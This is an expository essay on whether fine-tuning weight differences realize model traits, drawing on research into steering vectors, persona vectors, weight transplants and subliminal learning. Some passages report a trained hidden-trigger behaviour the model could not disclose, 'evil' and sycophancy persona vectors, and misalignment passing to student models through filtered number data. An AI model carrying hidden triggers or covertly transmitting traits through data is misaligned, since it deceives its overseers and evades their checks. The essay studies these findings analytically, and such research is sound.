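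An adapter on a single layer was enough to produce the effect. The researchers compared the vectors that this adapter added at 40 positions in two unrelated passages and found that almost all of them lay along one line. Constant vectors trained from scratch worked about as well as the adapter or better. The researchers could sometimes interpret the adapter's average vector by checking which tokens it favoured. For a model trained to play safe, these included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They hypothesise that the base model already represents the concept of risk and uses it for many purposes, so pushing the model towards this concept affects both its choices and its self-descriptions.

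The researchers also found a constant vector that produced conditional behaviour. They trained a model to choose the risky option only if a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes which earlier tokens the last position draws information from, so that position picks up the trigger when there is one. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the base model's settings for this process in every layer. However, neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a hidden trigger.

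The hypothesis fits less well with results from a task about recognizing mathematical functions, where repeating the training with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. If the base model had one ready-made direction per concept, training should find it every time. Gröger and colleagues also found that vectors for the same trait could differ a lot between runs, but points on the straight line between two such vectors typically worked as well as the two vectors themselves. It seems that a whole region of vectors can elicit a trait, and that training stops somewhere inside it.

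Training also finds vectors that simpler methods miss. Researchers often build a vector by averaging a network's activations while it shows a behaviour and subtracting the average while it doesn't. Gröger and colleagues tried this and two related recipes. The best of these vectors matched the trained one for bullet points, but for French, the pirate and the grumpy critic they had practically no effect or made the score slightly worse. So even where the base model has the ability, the difference has to supply precise information about how to reach it, which makes it more like a tuning dial than an on/off switch in the terms of the debate about causal specificity.

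### Rules the base model could not know

A constant vector can bring out behavior that was not already in the base model. In the map experiments, constant vectors learned arbitrary tables too, though they could hold only about 200 entries. With larger tables, the number of correct entries eventually fell, to 115 for a table of 500, while ordinary adapters still answered about 95 percent of that table correctly.

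An experiment on the lookup task separated the table from the ability to use it. The researchers trained 24 constant vectors on 24 tables and took their average, which should preserve what all lookups have in common and blur the individual entries. They trained a second set of vectors to hold the entries of one new table. With the average alone, the network behaved as if it were looking something up, but it invented the entry in 98 percent of its answers. With the entries alone, it wrote ordinary text. With both, it gave entries from whichever table the researchers supplied. The training therefore elicited the looking up and installed the table.

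Whether the behaviour extends to cases that the training didn't cover is therefore a better test than the size or simplicity of the change. A constant vector trained on just 8 examples of a trait produced 59 percent of the gain from training on 80, measured on questions that weren't in the training data. With a vector trained on 8 entries of a lookup table, the network answered 28 percent of the prompts about those entries and 0.1 percent of the prompts about the others. Eight examples can't contain pirate answers to every question, so most of the content of the network's pirate answers has to come from elsewhere.

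The researchers also examined the base model before any training. For six rules about lists of made-up words, they checked whether a weighted sum of the model's activations could predict the right answer. Across four models, the constant vectors learned only rules whose answers this sum could already predict. The sum could hardly predict the answers for one rule, which concerned the number of vowels. On this rule the constant vectors stayed near the chance level of 33 percent, but large adapters reached 55 percent in one model and 52 percent in another. An adapter can therefore add, at least to some extent, a computation that the base model lacks, while a constant vector cannot.

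### The same behaviour early and late in pretraining

The strongest evidence that the division of labour depends on the base model comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Gröger and colleagues trained two of these snapshots to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai and Bengali. The finished chat model wrote the training answers because the early snapshots could not.

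| What the researchers added | Writing systems produced after 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full adapter | 40 to 42 | 42 |
| Only its shared component | 0 | 37 to 40 |
| The adapter without its shared component | 0 | 0 |
| A separately trained constant vector | 7 or 8 | 38 to 41 |

The first snapshot had gone through about 0.2 percent of the first and longest stage of pretraining. An adapter could make it write in nearly all of the 42 systems, but neither component alone produced any of them, so both were necessary. By the second snapshot, the shared component alone was nearly sufficient. The two adapted networks behaved almost identically, so their behaviour alone would not reveal that the adapter contributed much more in the first than in the second.

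Even the early snapshot produced between 6 and 13 of the writing systems with two examples in the prompt and no further training. "Elicited" and "installed" are therefore better thought of as the ends of a scale, and a behaviour can move along it as pretraining continues.

### Personas in the base model

The four traits in these experiments are closer to roles the model takes on than to parts of its character. Most of the evidence on traits such as malice and flattery comes from Anthropic's *persona vectors*. Each vector is the difference between a chat model's average activations in answers that show a trait and in answers that don't. Adding the vector for "evil" to the model's activations led it to talk about unethical acts, and adding the one for sycophancy led it to flatter the user.

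Training on some datasets makes a model more evil or sycophantic as a side effect. When the researchers added the corresponding persona vector to the activations during such training, the model acquired less of the trait. Their explanation is that the vector already supplies the adjustment needed to fit the data, so there is less pressure on the weights to provide it. If this is right, ordinary training on the same data pushes the network along a direction it already had.

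But that work used chat models, so the direction could have come from their training as assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for it in 17 snapshots of a different model, OLMo-3-7B. A raw pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex does with a neighbour's lost wallet. Another model discarded answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

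Usable vectors could be extracted after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. The true onset may be earlier, since the method can't find a vector until the network writes coherent sentences. Vectors from these early snapshots still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. That is still more similar than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

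The traits appeared at different times. The "evil" vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked by the end of pretraining. The paper concludes that pretraining creates the personas and that later training mostly makes them stronger or weaker, but the evidence for this is thin for humour in this model.

Their conclusion fits a broader theory from *The Persona Selection Model*, a post by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, describes these characters as based on figures in the training data, including real people and fictional characters. In this theory, later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant, and users interact with it much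 as they would with a character in a story. In the summary, Anthropic also grants some truth to the simpler explanation that Claude, its chatbot, seems human because developers train it to respond warmly.

On this theory, most of an agreeable assistant's agreeableness comes from pretraining, and the weight difference from later training mainly selects it. The early persona vectors support the theory only with regard to the network's abilities. A network that can write a convincing story about a malicious Alex need not be malicious, just as a novelist who can write one need not be. Even if a push can bring out malice, that doesn't show that the network was disposed to malice before the push. The word "refines" also allows for later training to add something of its own, but the theory doesn't specify how much.

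### Random changes to the weights

If the base model already contains the abilities, even a random change to its weights might bring them out. Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that this happens. The method adds random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model many times and keeps the versions that do best on a task. A majority vote among these versions was competitive with standard training methods. Random changes that improved performance were extremely rare in small models but common in large, well-trained ones.

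Random noise contains no information about mathematics, and picking the best of 300 random changes adds at most about 8 bits, which is far too little to specify how to solve a word problem. So whatever the improved versions can do must come almost entirely from the base model.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the search with their 18 models. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 20 percent of the selected versions still did clearly better than the base model on new problems, with rates ranging from almost nothing to 87 percent. On the nine behaviours, the rate was about 1 percent. A few random changes produced bullet points or made a model better at repeating its input, but none made any model write in French or sound like a pirate or a grumpy critic.

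The researchers also measured how far they could rotate or rescale a trained vector before it lost half its effect, and the vectors for these three traits tolerated the least change. A random search is unlikely to find a vector that has to be so precise, which would explain why it failed here even though the base models could display all three traits on request. The evidence from random changes is therefore good for some abilities but weak for personas, which require a specific change that training finds.

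### From a sufficient push to a realizer

Gröger and colleagues use Aristotle's terms to say that the base model holds a behaviour in "potentiality" and that training makes it actual. They make no claim about realizers. But someone might argue that since a constant push is enough to produce the trait and can't contain much, the trait's real basis is the base model, which therefore realizes it.

The last step fails because the base model doesn't have the trait. In the experiments on French, fewer than 1 percent of the base models' answers were in French, compared with 67 to 100 percent of the adapted models' answers. A realizer has to guarantee the property that it realizes, and the base weights guarantee at most the *capacity* to answer in French. Someone who speaks French but always replies in English has the capacity without the habit. (Where a base model already has some of the trait,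 its own weights realize that much of it.)

Defenders of the weight difference can use the same evidence to argue that a trigger may still be a core realizer, as C-fibres are for pain even though they act by setting off activity in the spinal cord and brain, which produce many of pain's effects.

One objection to this is that a core realizer has to produce or *sustain* the property, while a trigger only starts it, like the match that lights a fire. An experiment with adapters shows that the comparison with a match is only partly right. The adapter was active either only while the network read the prompt or only while it wrote the answer. Across six tasks and behaviours, 83 percent of the gain remained when the adapter was active only during reading, and 12 percent when it was active only during writing. Within a single answer, then, the adapter usually works like a match, and the base model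 continues without it. But the next prompt needs the adapter again, so the adapter sustains the trait across prompts even if it only triggers each answer.

So the defenders' reply is good, at least for a push that the computer stores and adds separately. Such a push is a proper part of the system, is present on every input, and has its own function. But it can't explain why the answers are pirate answers. The same kind of vector with different numbers produces a polite butler or a fortune teller, and which character appears depends on how the later layers respond to those numbers. As in the toy network, which part counts as the core depends on the question. The push explains why this network talks like a pirate when its base model doesn't, but the base weights contain nearly all of the explanation of how it produces "matey".

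The success of a constant vector also doesn't show what realizes the trait in an ordinary trained model, because a network with a constant vector and a network with changed weights can share a trait without sharing a realizer. The experiments that keep or remove the shared component are more relevant because they take apart the adapter that training produced. But the shared component is an average that the researchers calculated over many inputs, and once an engineer has merged the adapter into the network's weights, the network never computes that average separately.

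The result also varies more when training can change the weight matrices freely, rather than only through the thin matrices of an adapter. The shared component alone then kept 69 percent of the gain on the traits, compared with 87 percent for adapters in the same comparison. On the traits and transformations together, it kept more than 90 percent in some models, but 13 percent in Mistral-7B and 2 percent in SmolLM2-1.7B. A separately trained constant vector still brought out almost all of the same behaviours in Mistral-7B. The base model evidently had the capacity, and adding a vector could bring it out, but the unrestricted training had produced the same behaviour by changing the network in some other way.

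## Moving the difference to another network

Two networks can acquire the same trait through quite different changes to their weights. Researchers can also make the same change to two different networks through a *transplant*, in which they take the weight difference from one base model and add it to another. This tests how much the effect of the difference depends on the original base.

### One difference, four recipients

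The difference (0, 3) turned the toy network (2, 0) into (2, 3). The table shows its effect on that network and three others.

| Base (w, v) | Score before | Network after adding (0, 3) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 3) | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | (−2, 3) | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | (4, 3) | 12 |

Before the transplant, all four bases score 0 and would give the same output as each other on any input, because their second weight, v, is 0. Yet the transplant gives four different scores, because the scores depend on w, which has no effect on the output until v is nonzero. So if a transplant works in one network, we can't infer that it will work in another that behaves the same way.

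### Personality vectors in related models

Sun and colleagues transplanted their personality vectors into several other models. The extraversion score of one model, which played Beethoven, rose from 2.4 to 3.9. The character had admitted to being shy at times before the transplant, but afterwards he denied it and called himself a genius.

They also transferred the vectors to a Korean and a Chinese model. In the original Llama model, training for high extraversion had raised the score from 2.80 to 4.48. The resulting vector raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. The vector for low extraversion had much less effect. Training had lowered the original model's score by 0.85 points, but transferring the vector lowered the Korean model's by only 0.15 and the Chinese model's by 0.12.

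Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode underlying traits rather than expressions specific to English, and the results for high extraversion support this. But all the recipients belong to the Llama 3.1 8B family, and two other choices also made the Korean transplant easier. The researchers added the personality vector at 1.4 times its original strength, and they kept only 0.6 of the Korean model's own difference from Llama, which left the recipient closer to the original base than the published Korean model is.

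### From one version of a model to the next

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved much larger differences. They subtracted the raw pretrained version of Llama 3.0 8B from its chat version and added the result to the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released a few months later. They also moved the corresponding difference from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.0. They wanted to save developers from repeating the chat training for every new release.

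On a test of following instructions, the older difference raised Llama 3.1's score from 36.4 to 83.3 percent. This is even higher than the 80.5 percent of Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1. The results on competition mathematics are more informative, because the two differences had very different effects there:

| Base model | Nothing added | Difference from Llama 3.0 | Difference from Llama 3.1 |
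|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 17.3% | 28.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |

Replacing the older difference with the newer one adds 16 points in one base and 20 in the other, while replacing the older base with the newer one adds only 1 point with the older difference and 6 with the newer. The difference therefore accounts for most of the variation in the score among these four trained networks. This is the best evidence so far that a difference can carry something of its own from one network to another. But if the two bases are nearly interchangeable for this purpose, replacing one with the other could not have changed the score much.

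Some transplants brought no benefit. Lin and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3.0 in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish and added each difference to the chat version of Llama 3.1. On a test of general knowledge in each language, this raised the newer model's score from 27.6 to 32.3 percent for Malagasy and from 27.7 to 43.2 percent for Turkish. The Sinhala difference had raised the older model's score from 23.3 to 29.0 percent, but it lowered the newer model's score from 33.0 to 32.3 percent. The newer model was already better at Sinhala than the older one was after training, so the difference may have had little to add.

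### Snapshots from a single training run

To find out when transplants work, Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining. Snapshots 1 to 3 come from the long first stage on general web text, and snapshots 4 and 5 from a shorter second stage with more science and mathematics. They trained each snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, which gave five differences, and added each difference to every other snapshot. The table gives the accuracy on school mathematics problems. A snapshot plus its own difference is the trained model.

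| Difference added | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| From snapshot 1 | 45.1% (own) | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| From snapshot 2 | 19.0% | 50.7% (own) | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| From snapshot 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | 60.4% (own) | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| From snapshot 4 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | 75.7% (own) | 77.1% |
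| From snapshot 5 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | 75.5% (own) |

The difference from snapshot 1 more than triples that snapshot's accuracy in mathematics, but it cuts the accuracy of snapshot 5, a later version of the same network, from 65.5 to 19.6 percent. By contrast, snapshot 5 does slightly better with snapshot 4's difference than with its own.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transplants work best between networks that are close together, but closeness can't be the whole explanation. The distance between snapshots 3 and 5 is the same in both directions, yet snapshot 3's difference improves snapshot 5 by almost 5 points, while snapshot 5's difference doesn't improve snapshot 3. Lin and colleagues also found that stronger base models benefit more from transplanted differences.

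Another experiment is close to the toy example. The researchers took the difference that turns the finished OLMo 2 base model into its chat model and added it to three snapshots, all about equally bad at following instructions. Their scores rose from 12.2 to 13.3 percent, from 15.7 to 68.3 percent, and from 16.1 to 72.1 percent. The snapshot that hardly improved was a very early one, which did no better than guessing on a four-choice knowledge test.

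### Straight lines between networks

Lin and colleagues describe the networks that exchange differences successfully as *linearly connected*. Two networks are linearly connected if every network on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as the two at the ends. The networks on the line between A and B have the weights

(1 − t) × A + t × B,

where t runs from 0 to 1. For example, the toy networks (2, 3) and (3, 2) both score 6, and the one halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5), scores 6.25. If we treat the score as the measure of performance, these two are connected.

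Two networks can compute the same function without being linearly connected. For example, suppose one network has the hidden units (2, 3) and (0, 0), and another has the same units in the opposite order. Both score 6. Halfway between them, each unit is (1, 1.5) and contributes 1.5, so the score drops to 3.

A linear connection between two networks plausibly helps a transplant, because small weight changes are more likely to have the same effect in both networks if performance doesn't drop suddenly between them. However, Lin and colleagues infer the connection from how well differences transfer between snapshots, and they don't report testing the networks in between. Their evidence therefore fits this explanation but doesn't test it independently.

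### Reordering the units first

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their units, one can reorder the difference to match the second network before adding it. Suppose base A has the units (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and training changes the first to (2, 3). The difference is (0, 3) for the first unit and (0, 0) for the second. Base B has the same two units in the opposite order. Adding the difference unchanged gives (−1, 3) and (2, 0), a network that scores 0. Swapping the two parts of the difference first gives (−1, 0) and (2, 3), which scores 6.

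Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, developed a method that does this for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. It has three steps:

1. Find the order of A's units that makes A's weights most similar to B's.
2. Apply the same reordering to the weight difference.
3. Add the reordered difference to B.

The first step is difficult because a transformer groups some of its units into *attention heads*, each of which draws information from other tokens in its own way. Mixing units from different heads would change what the network computes, so the method first matches whole heads, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units inside them, and then matches the units within each pair of heads. Rinaldi and colleagues prove that this doesn't change what A's attention layers compute, apart from the order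 of their outputs. They report that these transplants improve the new model's performance on the task without any training or data.

Reordering the difference gives a different list of numbers. But on Shapiro's criterion, reordering both the base and the difference inside A doesn't create a new realization, because the network still produces the trait in the same way. Anyone who thinks the difference realizes the trait should therefore identify it by what it changes, such as "the outgoing weight of the unit that has an activation of 2", and not by its position in a file.

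This helps the defender, because a failed transplant may only mean that someone put the numbers in the wrong places. But it also raises a problem for the defender, since the difference alone doesn't determine where its numbers belong in B. Rinaldi and colleagues work that out by comparing the two base models, so we need those models even to define what would count as the same difference in another network. In real networks the match is only approximate. B may have no unit that does quite what A's unit did, and then it is unclear whether the same change is possible in B at all.

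### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also move from one model to another without anyone copying weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, by prompting or training it. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed everything that didn't fit a strict format. A "student" model trained on these numbers named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

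In these experiments the effect depended on the base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both came from the same earlier checkpoint.

They also prove a theorem about why a shared base helps. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. A short calculation shows why when the student minimizes the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Write τ for the teacher's small weight difference from the shared base, and J for a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight at that base. The teacher's outputs then differ from the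 base's by about Jτ, and the student's first step is

s = η Jᵀ(Jτ),

where η is a small positive step size and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. To find out whether the step points in the teacher's direction, multiply s and τ weight by weight and add up the products:

s · τ = η |Jτ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. The result is zero only if the teacher's outputs on the training data match the base's. The calculation uses one J for both networks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes the same assumption explicit, noting that these responses are identical for teacher and student because they start from the same weights.

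*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps go in the same direction. The theorem also gives a condition under which transfer happens, but leaves open whether transfer can happen without that condition.

A variant of the toy network shows what the base contributes. Suppose the hidden unit feeds a second output, for numbers, through a weight u. The trait score is v × max(0, w) as before, and the number output is u × max(0, w). The base has (w, v, u) = (1, 1, 1). The teacher raises w to 2, so both outputs rise from 1 to 2. A student with the same base trains only to match the teacher's number output. Small steps raise w and u equally until both are about 1.41, where their product is about 2. The student's trait score is then also about 1.41,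 although it never trained on the trait.

A second student starts from (1, −1, 1). Its number output is the same as the first student's throughout, and its weights change by the same amounts, (0.41, 0, 0.41), but its trait score goes from −1 to −1.41. The same data therefore produces the same weight difference in both students, but that difference strengthens the trait in the first student and moves the second further from it.

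### A vector that passes from teacher to student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the trait gets through in language models. It involves *steering vectors*, which, like the persona vectors, change a network's behaviour when researchers add them to its activations. Blank and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a small Gemma model to love cats, among other things, had them write numbers, and trained an adapter for the same model on 10,000 of the results. Then they computed two vectors:

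- the teacher vector, which is the average activation with the cat prompt minus the average with a neutral prompt;
- the student vector, which is the student's average activation minus the untrained model's, both with a neutral prompt.

The student and teacher vectors became more and more alike during training, while a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment. Adding the student vector to the untrained model produced much of the preference. When the researchers replaced the student's activation along this vector with that of the untrained model, the student lost over half of the preference. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

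The explanation also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Across 16 animals, the better the teacher vector worked as a steering vector in Qwen, the more strongly the student picked up the preference (rank correlation 0.75). For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the numbers had an effect.

To explain why a different base model is a poor student, Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector both makes a model talk about cats and changes its numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes only the first effect. They found that Qwen's own vectors made Qwen better at predicting the numbers its teachers had written, whereas the corresponding vectors in OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting them. So when an OLMo student trains on Qwen's numbers, moving along its own cat vector doesn't help it predict them.

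In Qwen, neither adding nor removing the single vector accounts for the whole preference. Training all the weights instead of an adapter produced no subliminal learning, and neither did using the simplest training algorithm.

### Students with a different base

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) even calls shared starting weights a requirement. Later experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that differ in starting weights, in training data or its order, or in both. They trained two of these models themselves, because the published models that were supposed to differ only in starting weights turned out not to. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among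 those students. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
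| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance, so a shared base isn't necessary, although it usually makes the effect far stronger. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary text. The contrast also appears in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Each setting had one training run. Harder-to-learn abilities may not transfer between different bases at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's unrelated answers raised the letter-counting score of a student with the same base from about 27 to 59.8 percent.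 A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5 percent, practically the same as its control.

Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' sequences with random numbers that matched them only in frequency. Within the same model, these still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but at most 36 percent in OLMo. A student with another base could in principle pick up on frequencies too, which might explain some of the weak transfer.

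When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, a teacher built from the other model had more influence than one built from the student's own base. But these probabilities include those for animal names, so the trait is less hidden. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, removing the animal names stopped almost all of the transfer.

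Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students that were snapshots from different points in pretraining. Most of the variation in transfer followed the product of a number for the teacher and a number for the student, with a correction for how close the two snapshots were. Some snapshots were good teachers but poor students. As with w and v, neither factor contributes a share of the result that is independent of the other.

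Where the trait passes to a student in these experiments, it passes through information in the data. Each student develops its own weight difference in training, and different base models can arrive at the same preference by different changes. Pythia and OLMo don't have the same number of weights. The experiments therefore don't show that a weight difference can be moved from one network to another.

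### Telling the explanations apart

If a realizer has to guarantee the trait, one failed transplant shows that the difference doesn't realize it. But the defender of a core realizer never claimed that it guarantees the trait. A healthy kidney filters no blood in a patient whose arteries are blocked, but it could still have filtered the donor's blood. Likewise, v could still have played a crucial role in (2, 3) even though (−2, 3) failed.

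This is a good reply, but a surgeon transplants a whole kidney, whereas adding a difference transplants only the amount by which something changed. Suppose the recipient is (2, −3), which scores −6. Adding (0, 3) gives (2, 0), which scores 0. Copying the trained model's second weight, which is more like transplanting a kidney, gives (2, 3), which scores 6. Adding and copying gave the same result for the four recipients in the first table because their v was 0.

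Researchers could therefore try both copying a few trained layers into another model and adding the difference for those layers. If only copying produces the trait, the layers are a better candidate for the core realizer than the difference is. Copying the same layers from the untrained base would serve as a control. The comparison is useful only when the trait depends on a small part of the network, since copying every layer just copies the trained model.

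If both fail, the next step is to repair the recipient. In (−2, 3) the second weight would still multiply its input by 3, but nothing reaches it. Raising w to 2 brings the score to 6, while the same repair without the difference leaves it at 0. A repair that restores the effect but doesn't produce the trait by itself would show that the surroundings had blocked the effect. In what looks like a similar repair, Lin and colleagues added snapshot 1's difference to snapshot 5 and trained it further, which raised its accuracy from 19.6 to 78.6 percent. But the same training brings snapshot 5 to 75.5 percent without the transplant, so most of that recovery can't count as a repair.

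Successful transplants between closely related networks are also ambiguous, because we would expect them whether the content is in the difference or in what the bases share. Separating these explanations requires base models with different starting weights and different pretraining data, and several differences to test in each. If a difference trained for pirate talk produced a pirate in every base, and one trained for a polite butler produced a butler, the difference would determine which character appears. If the effects faded or changed as the bases became less related, the earlier successes would depend more on the similarity of the bases. The OLMo snapshots already suggest this for mathematics. Because the networks' units would have to be matched first, the experiment would also need random differences that go through the same matching, to check that the matching doesn't produce the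 trait.

We would also have to decide what makes two bases similar. In *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) trained small students to imitate a teacher on one task, then checked whether a second, hidden label could be read from the students' activations. The label was read correctly 74 percent of the time for a student that started from the teacher's weights and 62 or 63 percent for students that started from fresh random weights, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All these students' activations were very similar to the teacher's overall, but only the first student's were also similar along the direction that carried the hidden label. The evidence is weak, because the first student started from weights that had already learned the label, and a student with fresh random weights trained on different data reached 70 percent without much similarity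 in that direction. Still, it is a reason to compare bases in the parts that a trait depends on, not just overall.

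## Differences spread over many weights, and the reality of the trait

Copying or deleting part of a network is most informative when the trait depends on a small part. But training usually changes many weights, most of them only slightly. If no single change matters much, we might doubt that the difference between the networks realizes anything, or even that the scores reflect a single real trait.

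### Many small changes, and spare ones

Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units, and training changes each one so that it adds 0.006 to the trait score, for a total of 6. Deleting one unit lowers the score to 5.994, a drop of 0.1 percent, which would be lost in the noise of any real questionnaire. A researcher who deleted the units one at a time, restoring each one before deleting the next, would conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they produce the entire score.

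In another network, training builds two separate halves. Each half can supply 6 points, but the output is capped at 6. The halves are redundant, like the two signals that could each switch a model to French. Deleting either half leaves the score at 6, but deleting both brings it to 0. The table compares these networks with the toy network whose two weights multiply, trained from (0, 0) to (2, 3).

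| How the score arises | All parts present | One part removed | Only one part added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units that each add 0.006 | 6 | 5.994 | 0.006 |
| Two halves that can each reach the cap | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two weights that multiply | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If we judged the parts only by removing them, they would look trivial in the first network, useless in the second and all-important in the third. Researchers therefore have to remove parts both one at a time and in groups, and add parts to the base model to see what they do there.

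None of this makes the trait less real. The pressure in a tyre comes from many molecules, and letting one out makes no measurable difference, but the pressure still holds up the car. Likewise, the 1,000 units could together be a core realizer even though no single unit is one. In the network with two halves, there is a good case that each half is a core realizer, since either can produce the trait alone. This redundancy makes the trait harder to remove.

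A difference spread over many weights may not realize a single trait. The changes come in one file because one training run produced them, but they may have nothing else in common and could amount to many unrelated habits.

### One direction through many weights

A change that touches many weights can still be simple. The *rank* of a weight difference is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. A rank-1 difference is the product of one column of numbers, b, and one row, a. For example, b = (1, 2) and a = (3, 4) give

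ΔW = [3 4; 6 8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. All four weights change. But for any input x, the layer adds b multiplied by the single number 3x₁ + 4x₂, so the change in its output always lies along the line through (1, 2). In a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-1 difference can change all 16 million weights, although 8,000 numbers define it.

Conversely, the difference [1 0; 0 1] changes only two of the four weights, but it can move the output in any direction, so its rank is 2. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how many things changed. A rank of 1 in every matrix also doesn't mean that only one thing changed in the whole network, since a language model has hundreds of matrices and the difference in each can have its own direction.

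Researchers have found that a few activation directions are often enough to produce a trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding activation vectors for the Big Five traits scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, while fine-tuning scored 9.61. This agrees with Gröger and colleagues' findings on constant vectors, but neither result shows what ordinary training does to the weights.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure a trait along a single direction in a model's activations. They prompt the model to show the trait, to avoid it and to do neither, then find how far the neutral activations lie along the line from the "avoid" activations to the "show" activations. If a judge gives the model 10 points when it avoids the trait and 90 when it shows it, and the neutral activations lie 30 percent of the way along, the score is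 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34.

They report that these scores change much less than questionnaire scores when someone rewords the prompts. But this stability doesn't show that the trait has only one dimension, because the method ignores whatever lies off the line and would return one number even for a trait with ten dimensions. Ma and colleagues also offer a theory, which assumes that personality training changes activations almost entirely along the trait's direction. The lemma that describes such changes as nearly rank-one almost restates this assumption.

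### When a test measures something real

Psychologists have long debated whether a personality score measures anything. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. They contrast this with theories of validity that emphasize correlations and the meaning of scores.

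Taken alone, the second condition for a valid test seems to require only a difference-maker, not a realizer. If ten adapters for one base model lead to ten different agreeableness scores, the variation in the adapters causes the variation in the scores. Someone who thinks the weight difference realizes the trait might conclude that this difference is the attribute the test measures.

This can't be right, because two quite different adapters can produce the same score, and a valid test would then have found the same degree of agreeableness in both. Sun and colleagues' base model was already fairly agreeable, even though its difference from itself is a list of zeros. If the test measures agreeableness in that model, it isn't measuring a difference from that model. Also, every set of scores varies for some reason, but a difference-maker for the scores need not be the trait. In the study by Meyer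 and colleagues, it was mostly response bias.

The definition doesn't mention realizers, but its first condition is that the attribute exists. If agreeableness is a property of a physical system, each agreeable network must have a realizer for it. The complete set of weights is enough to meet this requirement, and nobody has to know how the weights produce the trait. Thermometers measured temperature before anyone knew that it had to do with the motion of molecules. So a valid test of a trait requires that the trait have realizers, but not that the weight difference be one of them.

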